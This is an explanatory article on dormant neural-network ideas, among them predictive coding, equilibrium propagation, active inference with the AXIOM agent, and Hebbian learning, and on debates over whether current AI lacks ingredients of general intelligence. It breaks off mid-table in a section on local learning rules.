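# Dormant neural network ideas proposed as missing ingredients of general intelligence

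## What a dormant idea is, and what critics say current AI lacks

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes from large sets of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Nearly all leading AI systems in 2026 are built around one kind of network, the transformer, and trained with backpropagation and gradient descent. Researchers have also kept working on other proposals for how a network should learn, signal or organise itself. A dormant idea is a published approach, at least several years old, that still has active supporters but does not match the best mainstream method at large scale. Eight families of ideas fit that description wholly or in part: predictive coding, Hebbian and other local learning rules, spiking networks, capsule networks, joint-embedding predictive architectures, continual learning, neuroevolution and neurosymbolic systems.

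Most of the interest in dormant ideas comes from the claim that today's methods lack something needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Several prominent researchers hold this view, and the supporters of each dormant idea think theirs could help supply what is missing. Opponents reply that more computation has usually beaten cleverer designs, so nobody should wait for a neglected idea. Others argue that if ideas take decades to go from publication to success, and AGI needs one that has not yet succeeded, AGI is probably far off.

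### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on. Most units also modify the total before passing it on, for example by replacing a negative total with zero, because otherwise a deep stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Training a network means adjusting its weights.

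A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3. The hidden unit computes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 3 × 1 = 3. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, which is (3 − 1)² = 4 if the right answer is 1.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. For each weight it needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and it then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. Backpropagation is the standard way to find those gradients, by passing the output error backward through every layer:

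- If the output rises slightly, the loss rises 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 times as fast.
- The second weight acts on the output through the hidden value, 1, so its gradient is 4 × 1 = 4.
- The hidden value acts on the output through the second weight, 3, so the error that reaches the hidden unit is 4 × 3 = 12.
- The first weight acts on the hidden value through the input, 2, so its gradient is 12 × 2 = 24.

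With a step size of 0.01, the second weight falls from 3 to 2.96 and the first from 0.5 to 0.26. The output is now about 1.54 and the loss about 0.29. Large networks are trained the same way, with billions of weights or more. One backward pass computes every gradient with an amount of computation similar to that of running the network forward, which is a large part of why backpropagation is so hard to replace.

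Backpropagation computes the direction in which to change the weights, and gradient descent changes them, so a rival idea can replace either one. In the example, the correction to the first weight depended on the second weight and the error at the output, neither of which is available at the first connection. This is the feature of backpropagation that bothers neuroscientists most, because a brain has no obvious way to deliver that information. A local learning rule avoids the problem by changing a connection using only signals available at that connection or layer.

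A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, applies the same machinery to sequences. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. A small ordinary network like the one above then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is small when the actual next token had a high probability.

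A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network trained first to predict text in this way and then with feedback on its answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Developers normally freeze the weights once training ends, so a deployed model can use whatever is in its current input but does not change from one conversation to the next.

### The ladder of tests

Researchers who propose an alternative nearly always start on small tasks, and the size of the task decides how much a good score means.

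| Test | What the network does | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognises handwritten digits, 10 categories | 60,000 grey images, 28 × 28 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Recognises objects, 10 or 100 categories | 50,000 colour images, 32 × 32 pixels |
| Tiny ImageNet | Recognises objects, 200 categories | 100,000 colour images, 64 × 64 pixels |
| ImageNet | Recognises objects, 1,000 categories | About 1.28 million photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels |
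| Language modelling | Predicts the next token of text | From about 100 million words in research tests to trillions of tokens in leading LLMs |

MNIST separates methods poorly. A network with no hidden layer gets about 92% of the digits right, so a new learning rule that reaches 98% has passed only an easy test. An ImageNet picture at the usual crop contains 192 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, and networks that do well on it need many layers. Alternatives to backpropagation tend to run into trouble in deep networks, since a flaw in the learning signal can grow with every layer it crosses.

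An idea works at scale when it matches the best mainstream method on the same large task (ImageNet or language modelling) with a comparable amount of training computation. This definition rules out two common kinds of overstatement. A paper may report that its method "matches backpropagation" when both methods trained the same small network, which scores far below the best known result for that task. Or the new method may match the accuracy but need many times the computation.

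### Four states an idea can be in

An idea is dormant if it has active supporters but does not yet work at scale. It is revived once it becomes a standard part of leading systems. It is absorbed if part of it enters mainstream systems but the original programme does not replace them. It is abandoned if it neither works at scale nor has active supporters.

Deep networks trained by backpropagation are a clear example of a revived idea. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986, but many machine-learning researchers preferred other techniques through much of the 1990s and 2000s. In 2012 a deep network trained this way won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Every leading system now relies on backpropagation.

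Neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit rules and logic, are harder to classify as dormant or absorbed. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence points out in its report *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) that logic solvers already verify computer hardware and software, and that generative AI systems call on outside tools such as calculators. By that measure, mainstream AI has absorbed part of the idea. But many neurosymbolic researchers also want symbols and rules inside the system's own reasoning, and leading LLMs do not work that way. That stronger proposal is dormant, so a verdict has to apply to a specific claim rather than a whole research programme.

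### What each family would replace

| Family | Part of today's systems it would replace | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | The learning rule (backpropagation) | Layers predict one another's activity, and weights change to shrink the local prediction errors |
| Hebbian and other local rules | The learning rule (backpropagation) | Connections change according to the activity at their two ends or within their layer |
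| Spiking networks | The unit, which passes on a number at every step | Units stay silent until their input crosses a threshold, then send a brief pulse |
| Capsule networks | The architecture | Groups of units jointly represent an object or part and its position, and pass information to the higher groups that agree with them |
| Joint-embedding predictive architectures | The training objective (predicting tokens or pixels) | The network predicts an abstract description of the missing part of its input |
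| Continual learning | The split between training and use | The system goes on learning after release without losing what it knew |
| Neuroevolution | The optimiser (gradient descent) | A population of networks mutates, and the best performers supply the next generation |
| Neurosymbolic systems | The purely neural design | Networks work together with explicit symbols, rules and logical inference |

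These changes differ greatly in how much they would affect current systems and hardware. A joint-embedding system can keep the transformer and backpropagation and change only what the network predicts, so a large laboratory can try one with its existing equipment. Spiking networks need specialised chips to achieve their main advantage, low energy use. Continual learning is a goal with several quite different methods, some of which leave the rest of the system unchanged.

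### What critics say is missing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that the gaps he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that matches every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He put it five to ten years away. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

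Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, goes further. He argues that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence because they lack a world model, an internal model that lets a system predict the consequences of its actions and so plan. In his view, language is the easy part, and the absence of household robots shows how much harder the physical world is. He left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which depends on the joint-embedding idea. The company aims to learn world models from video by predicting at the level of objects and concepts instead of pixels.

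The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. According to the news digest *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines* (2025), Sutton thinks LLMs lack world models, continual learning and goal-directed behaviour. He attributes this to their training objective, because a system that learns to predict the next token of human text does not learn from the results of its own actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of purely neural AI. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis want AI to have a framework of knowledge about the world and an understanding of cause and effect. Their remedy is close to the neurosymbolic family.

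Nearly everything on these lists is an ability, whereas the eight families are mostly mechanisms. Continual learning and world models connect directly to particular families, but none of the four names spikes, capsules or Hebbian learning as the missing piece. Supporters of those ideas must therefore also argue that only their mechanism can provide the missing ability. A laboratory might provide it with ordinary parts, for example by letting an LLM write notes to itself instead of giving it a built-in long-term memory.

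Some leaders of the largest AI companies reject the premise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same Davos meeting that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, and Kahn reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI is already starting to surpass the human level. Both have a commercial interest in LLMs, as LeCun does in the alternative. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that laboratories do not need a new approach as long as LLMs keep improving with scale, and that if progress stalls, they will quickly try ideas that have already been proposed.

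### What surveys of researchers have found

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides the dispute into two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether adding computation and data will keep producing gains, and the second is whether those gains, however long they last, lead to general intelligence.

The most quoted survey on what current AI lacks comes from AAAI. Its president, Francesca Rossi, convened 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and AAAI also put questions to its wider community, drawing 475 respondents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research,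 about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

The 76% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which concerns systems with physical bodies. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. AAAI warns of self-selection in the embodied AI results. The society also has a long history with symbolic AI (its first president, Allen Newell, was one of that tradition's founders), which may have influenced another result. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half of a system must be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. Only 35% agreed that artificial evolution, the parent field of neuroevolution, was a promising route to embodied AI.

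The question's wording is also open to interpretation. It covers all current approaches, although the headline in The Decoder narrows it to language models. "Scaling" can mean more than larger models and more data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also counts extra computation at the moment of answering, and the first commercial models built to do this appeared only in September 2024, when AAAI's panel was already at work. "Current" is the hardest word to interpret. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) took current methods to mean techniques already known, with no "qualitatively new ideas". On that reading every dormant idea is a current method, and a sceptical answer would count against predictive coding and spiking networks as much as against LLMs. The same answer from respondents who had today's dominant systems in mind would be much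 more favourable to the dormant ideas.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its latest five-yearly report more recently, in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 12-person panel found that scaling is limited by a shortage of new high-quality data and by the cost of computation. The panel thinks progress will now depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The panel is small and only partly independent of AAAI's work, since its chair, Michael Wooldridge, also sat on the AAAI panel and Peter Norvig contributed to both. Its view doesn't specifically support dormant ideas, because longer reasoning and smaller models are already mainstream.

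*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute between April 20 and May 11, 2026, that asked mainly about dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80% and, on the same assumption, a median year of 2047. The institute also defined AGI by paid work. The system must outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition does not require the household robot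 that LeCun says is missing, or the ability to match the greatest artists, which Hassabis's definition does require.

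## Predictive coding and active inference

Of the eight families, predictive coding is the most direct rival to backpropagation, because it replaces the learning rule and can leave the rest of a network unchanged. The name refers both to a theory of the brain and to a training algorithm, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and that the signals sent up carry only the errors in those predictions. Their model reproduced some puzzling recordings, such as those of neurons that respond strongly to a short bar and weakly to a longer one. A long bar is easy to predict from its surroundings, so it leaves little error to send upward.

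In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz used the same principle to train artificial networks on labelled examples. The networks' predictions run from the input towards the answer, the opposite direction from Rao and Ballard's. Therefore, how well the algorithm trains large networks does not show whether the brain works as Rao and Ballard proposed.

### Settling first, then learning

In an ordinary network, a layer's activity is whatever its weights make of the layer before. In a predictive coding network that computed value is only a prediction, and the layer's activity can differ from it. The difference is the layer's error, and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

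E = ½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

Here hₖ is the activity of layer k, and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the prediction that the layer's weights make from the layer before.

To train on one example, the algorithm first fixes the network's input and output to the example's input and correct answer, then adjusts the hidden activities until the energy stops falling. Next, it holds the activities fixed and changes each weight to lower the energy further. Each weight appears in only one term of the energy, so its update depends only on the error on one side of the connection and the activity on the other, which makes predictive coding a local learning rule.

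Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, where the input is 1, both weights are 1 and the correct output is 2. An ordinary forward pass gives a hidden value h of 1 and an output of 1. With the output held at 2, predictive coding minimizes the energy ½(h − 1)² + ½(2 − h)², which is lowest at h = 1.5. This splits the original error of 1 into an error of 0.5 at each layer. Each weight's update is the layer's error times its input, so the first weight increases by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, before scaling by the step size. Backpropagation on half the squared error would also increase both weights, but by the same amount, 1.

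The algorithm is less local than it appears. While the hidden value settles, the output error changes it in proportion to the second weight, so the error has to travel backward through a copy of that weight. Two other local learning rules, feedback alignment and the forward-forward algorithm, do not need this copy.

After training, a predictive coding network's output is no longer fixed to a correct answer. An ordinary forward pass then makes every prediction error zero, which is the lowest possible energy, so the trained network runs exactly like a standard one.

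### Nudging the output: equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced a closely related method, equilibrium propagation, in 2017. It works for any system that settles into a state of minimum energy, including physical ones such as a circuit of resistors. It adds a small multiple, b, of the ordinary loss to the energy, which pulls the output slightly towards the right answer instead of forcing it there. The system settles once without this added term and once with it. The difference between the two states, divided by b, approximates the gradient that backpropagation would compute.

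In the example, the energy with the nudge is ½(h − 1)² + ½(o − h)² + b × ½(2 − o)², where o is the output, now free to move. The hidden value settles at 1 + b/(1 + 2b), so the first weight's update is b/(1 + 2b). Dividing by b gives 1/(1 + 2b), which is 0.33 when b is 1, 0.83 when b is 0.1 and 0.98 when b is 0.01. As the nudge shrinks, this tends to backpropagation's value of 1. As b grows without limit, the undivided update tends to 0.5, the result of holding the output at 2. Standard predictive coding and backpropagation are thus the strong-nudge and weak-nudge limits of the same family of methods.

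If the nudge is too small, its effect is lost in rounding error. Nudging twice, once towards the answer and once away from it, and halving the difference gives a better approximation. In the example, this "centred" version gives 1/(1 − 4b²), so at b = 0.1 the update is about 4% too large instead of 17% too small.

### How far predictive coding has scaled

For most of predictive coding's history, researchers tested it on small tasks, and each group chose its own. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) built a common software library and compared six variants of the algorithm with backpropagation on the same networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that the best variant of each method classified correctly.

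| Network | CIFAR-10: predictive coding / backpropagation | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 (5 layers) | 89.5 / 89.4 | 67.2 / 66.3 | 46.4 / 44.9 |
| VGG-7 (7 layers) | 88.4 / 89.9 | 64.8 / 65.4 | 41.2 / 46.1 |
| VGG-9 (9 layers) | 87.2 / 90.0 | 60.7 / 65.5 | 41.6 / 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 (18 layers) | 70.4 / 93.2 | 29.5 / 72.3 | 16.0 / 58.0 |

At five layers, predictive coding matched or slightly outperformed backpropagation. Adding layers improved backpropagation's results but worsened predictive coding's, which were far behind at 18 layers. The comparison slightly favors predictive coding because it uses the best of six predictive coding variants but the best of only two versions of backpropagation.

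The likely cause lies in the settling phase. A forward pass usually sets the initial hidden activities, so all the error starts at the output and has to spread back through the network. In a three-layer test, Pinchetti and colleagues found that when the activities moved in small steps, the energy in the first hidden layer was about a million times lower than in the last. Early layers in a deep network therefore receive almost no learning signal. Large steps removed the imbalance but made accuracy much worse. Training was also slower. The seven-layer network took 54.6 seconds per pass through Tiny ImageNet, against 7.6 seconds with backpropagation.

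Later work took several approaches to the depth problem. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) rescaled the weights and the energy so that networks of more than 100 layers trained stably with little tuning. The networks were tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, so the result showed that very deep predictive coding networks can be trained, but not that the added depth was useful.

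The largest test of predictive coding so far came in June 2026 from the chip start-up Rain AI. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes a ten-layer network trained on full-size ImageNet images. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label was not among the network's five best guesses, was 13.23%, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The top-1 errors, which count only the best guess, were 33.81% and 32.35%. The predictive coding network's top-5 error was lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

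On CIFAR-100, nudging the output gave results similar to holding it at the right answer, but on a smaller version of ImageNet, nudging did much better when combined with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. So the method scaled further once it became more like backpropagation.

Predictive coding still does not meet the earlier definition of working at scale. Ten layers is shallow by modern standards, and the deep networks that won the ImageNet competition in 2015 had a top-5 error of 3.57%. Predictive coding also took much more computation. Kerjan and colleagues found that settling works best when the number of sweeps through the network is about equal to its number of layers, and the centred version settles twice. That implies about 20 sweeps per batch of images, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass.

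Results were similar for image generation on a smaller dataset. In *PotentialEP*, Gower (2026) used equilibrium propagation to train a predictive coding network to generate CIFAR-10-style images. The network's Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 3.64, compared with 3.54 for backpropagation (lower is better). Its weight updates pointed in almost the same direction as backpropagation's (cosine similarity 0.9998).

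### What is left to gain if the two converge

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* that, for linear networks much wider than they are deep, predictive coding's gradients converge to backpropagation's if the weights are scaled to keep training stable. The usual scaling makes the output explode as width grows. In experiments with convolutional networks and transformers, the gradients also lined up closely at large width.

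The linear case shows why. The energy after settling is ½ rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the error at the output of an ordinary forward pass and S is the identity matrix plus one term for each hidden layer. Backpropagation's loss is the same expression without S. In the small example, S is 1 + 1² = 2 and the settled energy is 0.25, half the ordinary loss of 0.5. Under the stable scalings, each added term shrinks as the network widens, so the difference between S and the identity depends on depth divided by width. The seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its ratio is under 1%.

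Innocenti's *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?* notes that the cortex has about six layers and roughly 10,000 connections per neuron. A brain could therefore, in principle, compute something close to backpropagation's gradients using only local updates. In the AI networks that matter most today, predictive coding takes more steps than backpropagation to compute nearly the same gradients.

One reply is that predictive coding learns more from each example. Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, measured "target alignment", which is how closely an update moves a network's output in the direction that would correct its error. Their simplest case has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The input and all the weights are 1, so both outputs are 1, and the right answers are −1 and 1. Only the first output is wrong, but changing the shared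 first weight moves both. With small steps, backpropagation moves the correct output half as far as the wrong one, and predictive coding moves it 40% as far. The matrix S⁻¹ partly cancels the distortion that the weights introduce, so later updates have less to correct.

This is a real advantage, and it bears on one of the gaps Hassabis named, learning from a few examples. But Oliviers and colleagues found it largest in deep, narrow and already trained networks. It should therefore shrink in networks much wider than they are deep, such as LLMs and the cortex, where S⁻¹ has almost no effect. Bogacz is an author of both papers, and their results are consistent, but together they make the sample-efficiency argument weakest for LLMs and the cortex, where supporters would most want it to hold. The experiments also used small networks, and the theory covers only linear ones. Laboratories that want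 better-aligned updates could also try natural-gradient methods, which correct backpropagation's updates directly but have had limited use at large scale.

The other reply is that predictive coding may be better suited to analog hardware. Backpropagation has to work through the layers in order, whereas predictive coding can update every layer's weights at once after settling. Innocenti estimates that fast settling would speed up training by a factor close to the number of layers. On a graphics processor, the repeated sweeps needed for settling cancel that gain. An analog device, where voltages or currents represent the numbers, settles through its own physics, so settling could be quick and use little energy.

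Gower makes the most concrete case for this. Many image generators run a large network hundreds of times in sequence to make one picture, and a physical system might replace all those steps with one continuous relaxation. A conventionally trained model of the right type could be transferred to such a device without retraining. In simulation, the transfer changed the image-quality score by at most 0.04.

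Nobody has built that device, and the evidence that someone could is thin. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could run predictive coding's settling phase efficiently, and they ran everything on graphics processors. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) presents a design for a digital chip with one small core per neuron. The time for one update grows in proportion to layer width, while the number of connections grows with the square of the width. However, that comparison assumes a competing processor that handles connections one at a time, and graphics processors handle thousands at once. The learning tests ran in a software model and covered five small regression problems.

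Attention is a harder obstacle because it multiplies signals by other signals. A circuit that does this passes information in only one direction, so a nudge at the output never reaches the components before the multiplier. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (Abbott and Machta, 2026) restores the backward path with extra circuit elements. In simulation, the circuit learned to find an earlier match for the last character in a short string and return what was stored near it, a simple version of how LLMs pick up patterns from their input. Abbott and Machta conjecture that physical systems need one-way elements like the multiplier to learn tasks of this kind efficiently, which would rule out the simplest analog designs for language models.

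If the hardware does arrive, it would mainly make computation cheaper. That would help whoever trains the largest networks, but it would not by itself provide continual learning, planning or the other abilities that critics say are missing.

### Free energy and active inference

Another line of work applies predictive coding's mathematics beyond training networks. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed Rao and Ballard's theory into the free energy principle. It holds that living things persist by keeping themselves in the states characteristic of their kind, and that one can describe this as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Friston has compared it to the principle of least action in physics, where experiments can refute specific models built on the principle but not the principle itself.

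Variational free energy measures how badly a set of beliefs accounts for what an agent observes. It equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the beliefs have moved from their starting point, and accuracy is how well they explain the observations. The energy of a predictive coding network is a special case in which every prediction error follows a bell curve of fixed width, so the free energy is half the sum of squared errors plus a constant.

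Active inference extends the idea from perception to action. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, define it through a second quantity, expected free energy, which the agent computes for each course of action it is considering:

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected value)

Information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change, and value is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's preferences assign to an outcome. The agent favours the action with the lowest expected free energy, meaning the highest sum of information gain and expected value.

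Suppose an agent can pull a lever that pays out half the time, or read a sign that shows which of two equally likely boxes holds a prize. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.7 to being paid on this turn and 0.3 to not being paid. Pulling the lever provides no new information and has an expected value of ½ ln 0.7 + ½ ln 0.3 = −0.78, so its expected free energy is 0.78. Reading the sign pays nothing, which has a value of ln 0.3 = −1.20, but it provides an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69. Its expected free energy is therefore 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51, and the agent reads the sign because this is lower.

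A reinforcement learning agent that maximized only its next reward would pull the lever. Friston and colleagues argue that the difference from active inference is fundamental, because standard reinforcement learning assigns value to states of the world, whereas information gain depends on the agent's current beliefs. The contrast is strongest with model-free methods, which learn directly which actions lead to reward. An agent that planned several steps ahead would also read the sign, since knowing the right box leads to more reward later, and many reinforcement learning systems already include an explicit bonus for exploring. Active inference uses a single formula to derive curiosity and reward-seeking from the same principle, but whether that produces better agents is an empirical question.

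### AXIOM

The most informative test is AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025), a game-playing agent from the company VERSES AI, where Friston was chief scientist. It uses no neural network or gradient descent, so it shares predictive coding's mathematical origins but not its algorithm. It is a stack of four statistical models. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third describes motion as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth learns when objects affect one another and when the player gains or loses points. AXIOM predicts the positions and properties of objects instead of pixels, which makes it somewhat similar to joint-embedding architectures.

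Each model starts small, and AXIOM adds a component when no existing one explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it tries merging similar components. Merging lets it generalise, for example from several separate misses to the rule that the player loses points when a ball reaches the bottom of the screen. Without merging, the average score in the game Gold fell from 190 to 45.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games they had designed. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs for each system and for a version of AXIOM that ignores information gain.

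| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

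Of the three full systems, AXIOM had the highest average in six games, tied for first in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. It learned Gold and Hunt before the other two had made much progress. It had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning added 252 to 534 milliseconds, which made AXIOM slower per step overall than BBF, which does no planning.

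Removing the information-gain term, which most clearly separates active inference from ordinary reward-seeking, raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games. Most of these gains were within the spread between runs, but those in Cross and Drive were clear. Heins and colleagues explain that seeking information sometimes led the agent into situations where it lost points, which can hurt when it has only 10,000 steps. Their results suggest that AXIOM's speed comes mainly from its built-in assumptions about objects and motion.

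Those assumptions also limit it. The researchers wrote them in by hand, and the games consist of single-coloured shapes that fit them well. With more practice, BBF and DreamerV3 improved in the games where they had looked no better than random. Heins and colleagues left Atari games and Minecraft, which DreamerV3 already plays, to future work, and they think this step will require an agent that finds its own starting assumptions. In December 2025 Friston and colleagues applied active inference to a puzzle in which the agent must work out a hidden rule by choosing what to look at. That agent too began with a model of the puzzle and had to learn only which response counted as correct.

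### VERSES AI's claim to a path to AGI

VERSES AI had promised far more than this 17 months before AXIOM appeared. On 19 December 2023, it took out a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* addressed to OpenAI's board. *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* opens with Altman's reply when asked whether LLMs would lead to AGI: "We need another breakthrough." VERSES AI believed it had one, and its *VERSES Identifies New Path to AGI and Extends Invitation to OpenAI* (2023) presented active inference as the alternative to LLMs and invited OpenAI to collaborate.

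The letter relied on a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to AGI first. VERSES AI's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* cites that clause and calls VERSES's route to AGI more promising than deep learning and LLMs. DailyAI's *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023) reports that a billboard outside OpenAI's headquarters read "Got AGI? Would you like to?" Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, attributed the claim of "a significant internal breakthrough" to VERSES.

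On 18 June 2026 VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations and pursuing "strategic alternatives", which usually means options such as a sale or merger. Companies fail for many reasons, so this is weak evidence against active inference as a theory. The published research is better evidence about the 2023 claim. AXIOM learned some simple games from unusually little data, which is a useful result, but it fell far short of the progress that would have triggered OpenAI's promise.

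## Hebbian and other local learning rules

Other local learning rules do not need the copied weights that predictive coding requires, and the oldest, Hebbian learning, uses no error signal. They need less computation per example than predictive coding, but most perform worse relative to backpropagation.

### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one brain cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. As a formula, the change in a weight w is

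Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit and η is a small step size. Both activities are available at the connection, so the rule is local.

On its own, Hebb's rule makes weights grow without limit. With an input fixed at 1, a starting weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the output equals the weight, and each step adds a tenth of the output to the weight. The weight therefore grows by 10% per step, reaching about 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50 and 13,800 after 100. A derivation in course slides from MIT shows that, for a unit with any number of inputs, the squared length of the weight vector changes at a rate proportional to the square of the output. That rate is never negative, so no input can make the weights shrink overall.

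In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added a term that fixes this:

Δw = η y (x − y w)

The subtracted term, y²w, shrinks a weight more when the unit is more active. In the example, a weight of 1 now changes by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. A weight of 2 changes by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 4) = −0.6, and a weight of 0.5 by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ +0.04, so both move towards 1. With several inputs, the length of the whole list of weights settles at 1. This is close to applying Hebb's rule and then rescaling the weights to length 1 after every step.

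### Why a Hebbian layer has no information about the task

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, showed that a unit trained this way tends to extract the principal component of its inputs, the direction in which they vary most. That direction may have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a unit must help tell cats from dogs and has two unrelated inputs. One measures the brightness of the photo and is either −10 or 10. The other measures ear shape and is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs. Brightness has 100 times the variance, so the weights settle at 1 for brightness and 0 for ears, and the output doesn't help separate the animals. Neither Hebb's formula nor Oja's includes the label or the loss, so the unit would learn the same weights from these inputs whatever the task.

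Task information is easy to add to a Hebbian rule when the layer has a known target t. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (Li and Choa, 2026) combines a Hebbian term and an Oja-style decay with a third term, (t − y)x, which pushes the output y towards the target. The network's output layer has such a target, but its first forward layer has none and learns from the Hebbian and decay terms alone. The test had only ten input sites and two associations to learn.

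The difficulty is therefore in the hidden layers. Hidden units have no target activity, so a learning rule needs another way to determine how each one should change. This is the credit assignment problem, which backpropagation solves with its backward pass.

### Four substitutes for the backpropagated error

| Family | What guides a hidden layer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | No error signal, only the layer's own inputs and outputs | Oja's rule, SoftHebb |
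| Random feedback | The output error, multiplied by fixed random numbers | Feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment |
| Layer objective | A score that the layer computes from its own activity | Forward-forward |
| Auxiliary classifier | The error of a small classifier attached to the layer | Greedy layerwise training, local cross-entropy |

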